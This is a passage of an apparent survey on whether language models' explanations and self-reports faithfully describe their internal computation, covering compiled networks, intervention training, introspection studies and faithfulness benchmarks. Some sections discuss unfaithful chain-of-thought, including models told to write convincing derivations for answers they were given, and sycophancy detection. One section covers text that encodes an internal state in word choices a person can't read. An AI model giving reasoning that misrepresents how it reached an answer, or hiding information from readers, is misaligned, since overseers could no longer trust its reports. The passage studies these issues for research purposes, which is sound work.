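| "explore unseen area" | Fetch green key | The agent follows the teacher's plan but describes it wrongly |

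High agreement between the sentence and the decoded subgoal may not mean that they are connected. Suppose that, over 1,000 steps, the sentence matches the bot's subgoal 950 times and the decoded subgoal matches it 900 times. The sentence and the decoded subgoal must then agree at least 850 times, even if separate parts of the network produce them. The 50 steps where the sentence differs from the bot's subgoal are more informative. If the decoded subgoal usually differs in the same way on those steps, the words and the internal plan are probably connected, but if it still matches the bot's subgoal, they probably aren't.

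The Action Generator also receives the sentence as input, so the probe may only be recovering the sentence. To check, we can train the same probe on the sentence alone, or replace the sentence and see whether the decoded subgoal and the agent's move both change.

Probes could also reveal parts of the plan that the sentences leave out. At step 3, the BabyAI bot and the key-first planner both produce "open red door to explore", but only the key-first planner already has the subgoal of getting the green key in its stack. We could train one agent on each planner's demonstrations and probe both agents for this subgoal. If the probe finds a difference, we can put the grey box beside the key and remove the subgoal from the key-first agent's activations. If the agent was using the subgoal, it should now go straight to the box.

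None of these studies makes all three comparisons. Bush and colleagues compared h with the agent's later moves and changed those moves by editing h, but had neither z nor w. Arghal and colleagues used A* to find the best moves, but did not probe for its search or score the model's written reasoning. Mehrafarin and colleagues had correct answers but no record of the steps from a reference program. Barker and Leonetti scored sentences against events. Hu and Clune's BabyAI agent has both z and w, so it is better suited to the full design, though they did not examine h.

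## Networks built or trained to carry out a known procedure

Hu and Clune's training did not force their agent to compute the BabyAI bot's plan internally. Other researchers have tried to specify the computation itself, either by writing a network's weights directly from a program or by training a network until its parts behave like the program's steps. Most of these networks do one small task and can't describe how they do it. Language models can describe their decisions, and researchers have taught some a decision rule and asked them to report it, but nobody knows exactly how those models carry out the rule.

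### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer in turn reads from these lists and adds to them. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers work on each token separately. RASP correspondingly has one kind of instruction that selects some positions and averages a value over them, and another that computes a value at each position.

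The program in the main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It first sets a variable, is_x, to 1 where the token is "x" and to 0 elsewhere. It then averages is_x over the current position and all earlier ones. For the input "x a x", is_x is 1, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 2/3.

| Position | Token | is_x | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
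| 2 | a | 0 | (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 |
| 3 | x | 1 | (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3 |

Tracr represents the program as a graph and works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It turns the first instruction into an MLP and the second into an attention head, puts them in the right order, and gives each variable its own dimensions in each token's vector. It then writes out the weights. The resulting network has 14 numbers per token. Twelve encode the input, one holds is_x, and one holds the fraction. The first attention layer does nothing, the first MLP writes is_x, the second attention layer writes the fraction, and the last MLP does nothing.

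Here h is as easy to read as the bot's stack. The attention head gives each of the three positions a weight of one third and adds up the results, so no variable ever holds the count of two. A commentary such as "I counted two x's among three tokens and divided" would therefore be unfaithful, even though its numbers are correct and most readers would find it plausible. We could establish this just by reading the program. Researchers needed a long investigation to reach a similar verdict on an ordinary model's account of how it added 36 and 59.

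Unlike compiled networks, networks that learn from data tend to store many quantities in overlapping dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a compression of the lists, and the fraction program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A program for sorting numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The compressed network seemed to store each item's target position as a single number, while the compiled one used a separate dimension for each possible position.

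This happened even though the training penalized differences at every layer. Once training can change a network's internal code, the original program may no longer describe h exactly, even when the output is correct. Lindner and colleagues also warn that passing a test on compiled networks is only "a minimum bar" for a method of interpreting real ones.

### Training a network to match a program under intervention

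Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, starts with an ordinary trainable network and a program. Researchers decide in advance which part of the network should correspond to each program variable. During training, they make the same substitution in the network and the program, and penalize the network if its output differs from the program's.

Suppose the program computes (a + b) × c and stores the sum a + b. The base input is a = 1, b = 2, c = 4, which gives 12. A second input, called the source, is a = 5, b = 1, c = 7, which gives 42. We run the program on the base input but replace its stored sum, 3, with the source's sum, 6, which gives 6 × 4 = 24. We then run the network on the base input and replace the activations of the part assigned to the sum with those from the network's run on the source input. If the network also gives 24, that part carries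 the sum in a form that the rest of the network uses correctly. Memorizing the answers 12 and 42 would not explain an output of 24.

Summed over many pairs of inputs, the training loss is

loss = Σ difference(program's output after the swap, network's output after the swap).

Hu and Clune's loss has no such term, but one could add it. The BabyAI bot would be the program, its top subgoal would be the variable, and some part of the Action Generator would be the component matched to that variable. After swapping in a subgoal from another episode, we would train the agent to make the move that the bot makes with that subgoal in its stack. The agent could then no longer get a perfect score just by matching the bot's sentences and moves on ordinary episodes.

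The method can give a perfect score to a network that the program describes incompletely, because it never intervenes on parts of the network that correspond to nothing in the program. For example, a network meant to compute 3x + 2 might have one part that computes this correctly, a second that adds x, and a third that subtracts x. For x = 4, the output is 14 + 4 − 4 = 14. Swapping the first part's value always has the right effect, so the network gets a perfect score. But if we replace the second part's value with the one it would have for x = 10, the output becomes 14 + 10 − 4 = 20, which the program can't explain.

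*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) closed this loophole with a strict version of the training, which also swaps the activations of parts of the network that correspond to nothing in the program and penalizes the network if its answer changes. The training still rewards correct answers when no activations are swapped.

They used the method to make 86 small transformers with known circuits. A circuit is the set of components that carries out a task. The programs for 85 of the transformers came from Tracr. The last one performs indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop and John gave a bag to" with "Mary". Its program is a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had proposed for the language model GPT-2.

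### How far the known circuits hold

Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the Tracr-based networks and the sentence-completion network in detail, and added the others later. They trained the 16 until every swap of a program variable had the right effect on the validation inputs and no swap outside the circuit changed the answer. They then measured how often swapping each component's activations changed the output. In the strictly trained networks, components outside the circuit had little or no effect. In networks trained with the original method, several had a large effect, so the loophole was a problem in practice.

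In a second check, the researchers replaced each component's activations with their average, and again only components in the circuit mattered. But when they set activations to zero, some components outside the circuit mattered too. They acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that many researchers consider this kind of test unreliable. Strict training allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a value that is the same for every input. Setting the component's activations to zero would remove this value, which the rest of the network depends on, and that may explain the result.

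The evidence also covers only inputs like those in training. An outside component that stays constant on those inputs could start to influence the answer on unfamiliar ones. The researchers know which attention head or MLP performs each step, but not how the numbers inside it carry out that step, so even here z describes h only to a certain level of detail.

Strictly trained networks resemble normally trained ones more than compiled networks do. In an example with the fraction program, the weights of one MLP were distributed much like those of a normally trained network, whereas most of the compiled network's weights were zero. An automatic tool for finding circuits also behaved more like it does on normal networks when it was run on strictly trained networks than when it was run on compiled ones. But each strictly trained network performs only one task, and the networks' gradients, which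 measure how small changes affect the output, were unusually small. The networks are useful for testing methods of measuring faithfulness, but they don't write explanations of their own.

### Putting a program into a language model

A network that already writes text would be a better subject. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, trained the pretrained language model GPT-2-large to carry out three compiled programs: checking that brackets balance, counting the letter "x", and adding two numbers. They ran GPT-2 and the compiled network on the same inputs, and trained GPT-2 so that a linear map from its activations reproduced the compiled network's activations, layer by layer. The full loss was

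loss = task error + mismatch with the compiled network + change in predictions on ordinary text.

The last term helps GPT-2 keep its existing abilities. To make the model rely on the program's variables, the researchers also split its activations into the part the linear map can read and the remainder. They then swapped the remainder with another training example's, so any information stored only there would come from the wrong problem.

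The injected models scored 99.9% on brackets, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition, close to the scores of a version fine-tuned without the program. Their predictions on unrelated text barely worsened. Adding noise to the directions that carry the program's variables reduced accuracy much more than adding noise in random directions, which is good evidence that the models use those directions.

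Results on unfamiliar inputs were mixed.

| Unfamiliar test | With the program | Without the program |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets, three times as long | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Addition with cascading carries | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition of four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting, three times as long | 2.8% | 3.5% |

Some of the researchers' tests went beyond what the compiled programs support, so a low score doesn't always count against the method. But Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the models don't seem to represent the same variables on inputs very different from their training data. For brackets, the program may describe the model well far beyond the training examples, but for addition and counting it seems to do so only on inputs close to them.

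This model has a partly known mechanism and can also write sentences, but Vergara-Browne and Soto did not ask it how it had added two numbers. Its answer might have revealed little about whether models can describe their own computation, because GPT-2 is weak by current standards.

### States that the answer must pass through

In August 2026, Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, took a simpler approach and built networks with no way around the intended steps. The input is four numbers from 0 to 15, and the calculation is

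z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16, z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16, answer = z₃ mod 8,

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. The part that computes z₃ receives only z₂ and d, and the part that gives the answer receives only z₃.

For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), z₂ is 4, z₃ is 21 mod 16 = 5, and the answer is 5. If we replace z₂ with 12, z₃ becomes 61 mod 16 = 13, but the answer is still 13 mod 8 = 5. The two runs have the same input and answer but different internal states, much as the BabyAI bot and the key-first planner can make the same moves with different stacks. Belay trained five ordinary feed-forward networks and three transformers of this kind, and in all eight the later states responded to interventions as the formulas predict. Together, the architecture and the interventions show that the networks causally use z₂.

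Belay then tests a way to put evidence of that state into text. A separate mechanism records z₂, checks the record cryptographically, and generates short reports from a template with several interchangeable words, such as "Here", "Now" or "Presently". Each value of z₂ makes a different half of the options slightly more likely. In a final test of 128 pairs of runs for each architecture, a detector for these patterns identified the right state in every run.

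The text therefore depends on h, but only because an external program makes it. The wording encodes the state in a way that a person can't read, and the literal content is even less informative. The reports include a number for z₂. Belay kept this number the same in both runs of a pair although the actual state differed, so it can't be right in both.

Belay also trained three transformers on the answers alone, with no forced states, and all three learned the task perfectly. In the one Belay examined, linear probes at 20 locations identified z₂ at most 23.8% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. But the answer depends only on z₂ mod 8, so a network could solve every problem without distinguishing 4 from 12, and therefore without representing the state that the formula specifies.

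### Models that report their own decision weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, worked with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which can answer questions about themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect these models' activations, so the researchers controlled the decision rule instead of the network. They invented 100 agents, each with its own type of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. Each choice involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. An agent prefers the option with the higher score,

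score = weight₁ × attribute₁ + … + weight₅ × attribute₅,

with every attribute rescaled to a common range.

In a simplified version with two attributes, Macbeth's weight might be 100 for quiet and −40 for floor area. A condo rated 0.8 for quiet and 0.9 for area scores 80 − 36 = 44, while one rated 0.5 and 0.1 scores 50 − 4 = 46, so Macbeth takes the noisier, smaller condo. Since the weights are random, general knowledge about what people want in a home doesn't help a model guess them.

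The researchers fine-tuned each model on 50 choices per agent without showing it the weights. They then had the model make new choices and used those to estimate the weights it was applying. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute. It could not see its earlier choices, so it could not work out the weights from them.

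| Correlation between reported weights and those estimated from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Agents outside the fine-tuning, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Agents outside the fine-tuning, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

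A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.75 means about 56%. Researchers have found correlations of up to about 0.80 in people. For the third row, the researchers trained a model on correct reports for half of the agents and tested it on the other half, so it could not have memorized the test answers.

The last two rows concern 100 new agents, whose preferences the models had to make up themselves. This is evidence that the training improved reports about weights that nobody had instilled. But a model might choose a quiet condo because people generally like quiet, and report a high weight for quiet for the same reason, without using any information about its own decision. Training on reports might then help it express this common knowledge on the required scale. The result for random weights is harder to explain this way.

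In terms of the four questions, the intended weights are z, the reported weights are w, and the choices are a. The reports are fairly accurate about the instilled rule and fairly consistent with the choices. The estimated weights summarize behavior but don't measure h, because a network could make nearly the same choices by comparing each condo with remembered examples instead of adding up weighted attributes.

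### The dispute over introspection

Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether their models introspect. Fine-tuning on choices might also have taught the models to describe those choices correctly without introspecting.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, develop this into a general objection. They call a report introspective in a strong sense only if it depends on internal information that the input alone does not provide and the model produces it from a representation of its own processing. They describe Plunkett and colleagues' study as the most carefully controlled positive result in the field and accept that it does well on the first requirement, at least for an observer who sees only one conversation. An observer who could sample many choices could estimate the weights without access to the model's internals.

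Their main doubt is about the second requirement. While learning Macbeth's choices, the model may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth prefers low ceilings". When asked for a weight, it could retrieve this as it would a fact about Paris, without monitoring how it makes a decision. The design also measures lasting preferences rather than the computation behind a particular choice.

Singh and colleagues' own experiments test other kinds of self-report. In one, models predict labels that researchers derive from the models' activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the initial encoding of the input did at least about as well, so success doesn't require access to later activations. In another, a model must detect when researchers have injected a concept into its activations. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt was unusual, for example because it told the model that it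 was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too, and could not reliably distinguish the two cases when given a separate answer for each. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack the ability.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Early in the model's training, a linear probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than guessing. The finished model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. But even before training, when the network's weights were random, a probe identified the sentence 37.2% of the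 time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The disturbance is easy to detect from the activations, so a model that reports it correctly may have no wider access to its own computation.

Other evidence is mixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on that behavior did. But in a study by Song and colleagues, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

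Faithfulness requires less than introspection in Singh and colleagues' sense. If the model stores Macbeth's preference for low ceilings in one place and uses it both to choose a condo and to report a weight, the report accurately describes a cause of the choice, whether or not the model also represents the preference as its own. A stored fact is a problem for faithfulness only if the model keeps separate copies for choosing and reporting. The copies could agree because both came from the same training examples, and the report would then be accurate without describing what produced the choice.

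### Do choices and reports have a common source?

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) partly answer the objection in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* by looking for such a common source. They repeated the design with Qwen3 models, whose activations and weights anyone can inspect. They trained adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model) on the choices of 100 characters, but never on reports.

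In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, accurate reports appeared long after good choices. After 1,000 training steps, the correlation between its choices and the intended weights was already 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. By step 3,000, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report accurately. (The researchers call the second figure faithfulness, though in the terms used here it measures consistency. They use "grounding" for a causal link between the report and the process it describes.)

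When the researchers removed the adapter layer by layer, they also found that the later version depended on layers about five or six places earlier than the first version did. They suggested that a model can only report a preference if it stores that preference in early enough layers for its existing language abilities to use. To test this, they took a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report accurately and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

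They then trained small adapters, each for one new character, with 32 on top of the early version of the large model and 32 on top of the late one. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the models with accurate reports, but on layer 49 in the others.

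A causal test supported this. The researchers switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this recovered. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share, so two fully separate copies are unlikely to be the general explanation. But all the accurate models were built on one late version and all the inaccurate ones on one early version, so this comparison can't fully separate accurate reporting from other effects of longer training. The two groups' scores also overlapped, and Atkinson and colleagues claim only to distinguish groups, not to diagnose individual models. A model with a low score and accurate reports might be what they call a correct confabulator.

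Even if a preference comes from the same source in both tasks, we still know little about how the network then uses it. A model might use Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings in both tasks but combine the five attributes in a way that no list of weights describes.

### Reports of a value that researchers can overwrite

The true value of a single neuron is known exactly. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report internal quantities such as a neuron's activation at a given word. Ordinary fine-tuning produced accurate reports on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports often did not reflect the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to guess the value from other information that usually accompanies it, which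 the researchers call causal bypass.

Their remedy resembles interchange intervention training. For part of the loss, they overwrote the neuron with a random value and trained the model to report that value. This largely fixed the problem in the middle layers and improved reports on unfamiliar kinds of text, but the ability did not transfer to neurons or layers outside the training. The reports are also very limited. For neurons, they are numbers from an added output layer instead of words, and Tang and colleagues concede that one could call the result a probe. The reports also don't explain a decision, because they give a quantity without describing what it contributes to.

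Reports of decision weights may involve a similar bypass. Plunkett and colleagues could not test this by overwriting Macbeth's ceiling-height weight in GPT-4o, because they had no access to the model's internals and nobody knows where, or whether, the model stores such a number.

### The experiment that is still missing

Each design therefore leaves out something that another provides.

| Design | What researchers know about h | What the network can report |
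|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | Every step | Nothing |
| Strict interchange training | Which component performs each step, on familiar inputs | Nothing |
| Program injected into GPT-2 | Where the program's variables are, on familiar inputs | Ordinary text, but nobody asked about the program |
| Forced intermediate states | Two states that determine the answer | Nothing (a separate program writes the text) |
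| Instilled decision weights | In open models, roughly which layers matter | Five weights for each type of choice |
| Trained reports of neurons | The exact value of one quantity | That value |

None of these studies combines a known mechanism with a model that can talk about it. Of those who studied models that report on their decisions, Atkinson and colleagues come closest, but they found only where the relevant information is located and did not identify the procedure that uses it.

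One could combine the existing methods by teaching a capable open model Macbeth's preferences, using strict interchange training to assign each of the five weighted attributes to a chosen component. We would leave its reports untrained. Suppose the weight for ceiling height is 80. We would change it to −80 inside the network, without changing the prompt, and check that the model now chooses condos with low ceilings. Then we would make the same change while asking the model for its weights. If it reported about −80, its report would depend on the same quantity as its choice. If it still reported 80, its report would depend on another copy of the weight. Strict training would have prevented that copy from affecting the choice, but not from affecting the report.

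We could also ask the model to describe its procedure in a sentence, such as "I multiplied each attribute by a weight and added the results", and compare that with the steps we had trained it to perform. Many published explanations of how to compare options contain similar sentences, so a correct one would be weak evidence by itself that the model was reporting its own computation. We would need a second model that makes the same choices by another known procedure, such as rejecting any condo with high ceilings before comparing the rest. If both models gave the same explanation, at least one would be describing a computation it had not performed.

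## Using known cases to test measures of faithfulness

Researchers can test a measure of faithfulness on explanations whose faithfulness they already know. Suppose we knew that a network ran the BabyAI bot's plan. At the red door, the explanation "I'm opening this door to look for the grey box" would be faithful. "I'm opening this door to get the green key" would be unfaithful, although it would be faithful for a network running the key-first planner, which makes the same move. A good measure should give the first explanation the higher score.

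Compiled networks would provide the most reliable test cases, because we know every step they take, but they can't read or write explanations. Researchers have therefore looked for labels elsewhere, and labels from different sources are evidence of different things.

### Diagnosticity

The diagnosticity of a measure is the share of pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

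D = (pairs where the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs).

Here are invented scores for ten pairs.

| Pair | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Right |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Right |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Right |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Wrong |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Right |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Right |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Tie |
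| 9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Wrong |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Right |

The measure is right on six of the ten pairs, so D = 0.6. A measure that picked at random would have about a 38% chance of getting at least six right, so a real test needs hundreds of pairs.

Ties count as failures, which matters for measures that output only "faithful" or "unfaithful". If we label every explanation with a score of at least 0.5 faithful, only pairs 1, 4 and 6 are judged correctly, five pairs are ties, and D falls to 0.3. Labeling each explanation by coin flip would give a D of 0.25 on average, not 0.5, because half of the pairs would be ties.

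### Editing what a model knows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created known cases by changing a language model's knowledge. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they told one copy of the model that she is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first copy but not to the second.

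Three other tasks use the same principle. In the counting task, the model counts the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". The edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture, so the answer is still two. In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...". The edit changes a country's capital, so the model should have to rely on Paris being a city in France rather than its capital. The multi-step task changes one fact in a longer argument. For example, Genghis Khan has seven children in one version and eleven in the other, both more than Julius Caesar's three.

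In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made the edit by adding a new fact to the prompt, with an instruction to use it. They prepared the explanations separately because the model's own often omitted the edited fact. They tested seven measures, one in two forms. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B.

| Measure | Sign of faithfulness | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step |
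|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cutting a third of the text changes the answer's probability | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | Replacing the text with dots changes it | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | Putting an error in the text changes it | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the text does not change it | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
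| CC-SHAP, text before answer | Text and answer depend on the same input words | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP, text after answer | The same | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Simulatability | The text helps another model predict the answer | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Counterfactual edits | The text mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

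Only paraphrasing scored above 0.5 for both models on every task, and just five of its eight results were statistically significantly better than chance. No measure did significantly better than chance on the multi-step task, which had only 200 questions.

The filler-token measure did well on facts with Qwen but ranked most pairs in the wrong order with Gemma. This may be because it counts any change in the answer's probability, including an increase. An explanation that contradicts what the model has been told may lower that probability, and replacing the explanation with dots would raise it again. The measure would then score the contradictory explanation as the more faithful of the pair.

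The scores near zero make the measures look worse than they are. Simulatability and counterfactual edits give coarse verdicts, so most of their failures are probably ties. Ties are almost unavoidable for counterfactual edits here, because an explanation prepared in advance won't mention a randomly inserted word. Zaman and Srivastava also scored yes-or-no versions of the four tests that alter the text, and the filler-token score for Qwen on facts fell from 0.824 to 0.008. They conclude that continuous measures are more diagnostic, which is true by their definition, but part of the gap comes from counting ties as failures.

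### When the edit is incomplete

If an edit fails, the labels may be wrong. Suppose that a share q of the pairs have the right labels and that the labels are reversed in the rest. If the measure is equally good on both groups, its apparent diagnosticity is

q × D + (1 − q) × (1 − D).

With D = 0.9 and q = 0.6, this is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58, so an excellent measure looks little better than chance.

Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by comparing the perplexity of the two explanations, which measures how poorly the edited model predicts each text. The faithful explanation should have lower perplexity. It did in nearly all pairs in the fact task, but in fewer than half in the analogy task, perhaps because the new capitals conflicted with well-known facts. The highest score in the table, CC-SHAP's 0.94 for Gemma, comes from the analogy task, which therefore has the least trustworthy labels.

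Passing this check doesn't guarantee a good label. A model that has just read in its prompt that Rihanna is a researcher will find that statement unsurprising whether or not it uses the statement to answer. In the counting task, researchers can't detect a failed edit from the answer, because a model that ignored the edit would also answer two. They know which fact they gave the model, but the label also depends on the assumption that the model used this fact to reach its answer.

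The results also depend on the editing method. Zaman and Srivastava repeated three tasks with MEMIT, which edits a model's weights instead of its prompt, and found correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the two sets of scores. But simulatability and counterfactual edits score almost zero under both methods, which inflates the correlation. Without those two measures, the correlation for the fact task is about −0.37. On that task, filler tokens was the best measure with edits in the prompt, but its score fell from 0.82 to 0.46 with MEMIT.

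Calibration on one model may not carry over to a larger one either. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen models, the diagnosticity of paraphrasing rose from 0.74 to 0.94 on counting but fell from 0.71 to 0.40 on analogies.

### Labels from human readers

For FaithCoT-Bench, Shen and colleagues used two expert readers instead of edits. The readers looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps. They settled disagreements by discussion and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, so their close agreement partly reflects the procedure. The label means only that two informed readers found such signs in the text.

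*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reanalysed a later release with 1,303 fully labelled cases. It used the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfaithful case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Unlike diagnosticity, the AUROC compares explanations of different questions and counts a tie as half a success.

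They found that one can predict the labels fairly well without looking at the reasoning. Of the 340 unfaithful cases, 233 had wrong answers, and of the 963 faithful ones, 682 had right answers. A detector that simply flags wrong answers therefore has an AUROC of

½ × (233/340 + 682/963) ≈ 0.70.

None of the purpose-built measures tested did better, except a language model asked to judge the text, which scored 0.78. It scored 0.83 on correct answers but 0.68 on wrong ones, where no other measure was detectably better than chance. The judge's success is hard to interpret because it reads the same text as the annotators. If both respond to skipped steps, they will agree whether or not skipped steps indicate anything about the model's computation.

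A measure that does intervene on the text did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.35 for detecting unfaithful text. It removes each step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the model's answer, on the assumption that the answer should depend more on a faithful text. Among correct answers, removing a step changed the probability by an average of 0.23 when the reasoning was labelled faithful and 0.41 when it was labelled unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the missing step again, while a justification built around a fixed answer no longer supports that answer when a step is missing. On this view, the measure detects how strongly the answer depends on the text. They found the same reversal in cases built with planted hints, though they acknowledge that this construction favours their explanation.

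The labels need checking. When Angdembay and colleagues began, the codes for right and wrong answers were swapped in the documentation, which the maintainers later corrected. The proportions also depend on the release, with wrong answers accounting for 69% of the unfaithful cases in the later version but 52% in the counts that Shen and colleagues published.

A detector can do well on staged examples without detecting the kind of unfaithfulness that readers find in ordinary text. To create clearer cases, Angdembay and colleagues gave seven models the correct answer and told them to write a convincing derivation. Probes could distinguish these texts from genuine solutions in every model, but they did not transfer to the reasoning that the experts had labelled unfaithful in the two models where the team tested this.

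### Labels from what a model does

Another approach is to check whether an explanation correctly predicts behavior. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench around three agents for the survival game Crafter. They trained one to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. A language model then explains an agent's decision using tools for analysing the agent.

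To score the explanation, a second language model derives five predictions from it. Each one specifies a change to the game and the action the agent should then take. For example, if the explanation is that the agent is making a pickaxe to mine iron, a prediction might be that it would do something else if the iron were gone. The researchers make each change, run the agent and count the correct predictions, so no person or model has to judge whether the explanation is right.

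In 41 scenarios, the best existing method scored 0.20. The researchers' own method, which tests the claims in a draft explanation before finalizing it, scored 0.46. Without that step, the explanations were equally fluent but scored 0.17. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it and the benchmark test claims in much the same way, by changing the game and running the agent. The benchmark's tests also depend on the explanation, so one that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests.

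A correct prediction shows only that the agent acts as the explanation implies. The same explanation would get the same score for the BabyAI bot and the key-first planner unless one of the changes made them act differently. The explainer may also predict behavior without learning anything about the agent. Kim and colleagues found this problem with models that classify people from tables of data, where guessing would score 0.5. A language model that could not examine the classifier scored 0.78 on predictions of criminal reoffending. When the researchers retrained the classifier without its most important input, the number of prior crimes, the score fell to 0.54. The explainer had apparently relied on general knowledge of what such classifiers do.

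*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (ICML 2026) uses objective facts about a model's behavior differently. Its nine tasks test what one can learn from a given piece of reasoning. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who created the tasks, write that most involve predicting a future action, detecting the effect of an intervention, or identifying how the reasoning compares with the model's other attempts. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* has a similar set of five tasks, including recognizing sycophancy, predicting when the reasoning will stop, and flagging answers that are unusual for the model.

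Human readers and leading language models with optimized prompts often did no better than chance on the nine tasks. Probes, word-frequency methods, language-model readers and an agent with interpretability tools each had strengths, but none was best on every task. A combination of methods beat the human readers on six of seven tasks. The researchers focused on test data unlike the training data, because good results on familiar data often came from shortcuts.

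These labels show that something happened, such as an intervention or an unusual answer, but not that the text was unfaithful. A model could faithfully write out how it reached an answer without any sign that it would reach a different one in nine attempts out of ten. Failure on such a task is evidence of limits on what can be learned from reading the text, which may come from omissions or from facts that no single text could contain.

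### Describers that may not read the activations

Researchers have also trained language models to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. These descriptions need calibration too, because the describing model can add information from its own training. For example, the target model may be processing the words "United States" when the description correctly gives the currency as the dollar. The activations may have contained the currency, or the describing model may have decoded only the country and supplied the currency itself.

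*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods with a baseline that was given the input text but no activations. LIT trains a describer to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without that training. On six kinds of factual question, with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and describer, the baseline and LIT each averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline did better than both methods.

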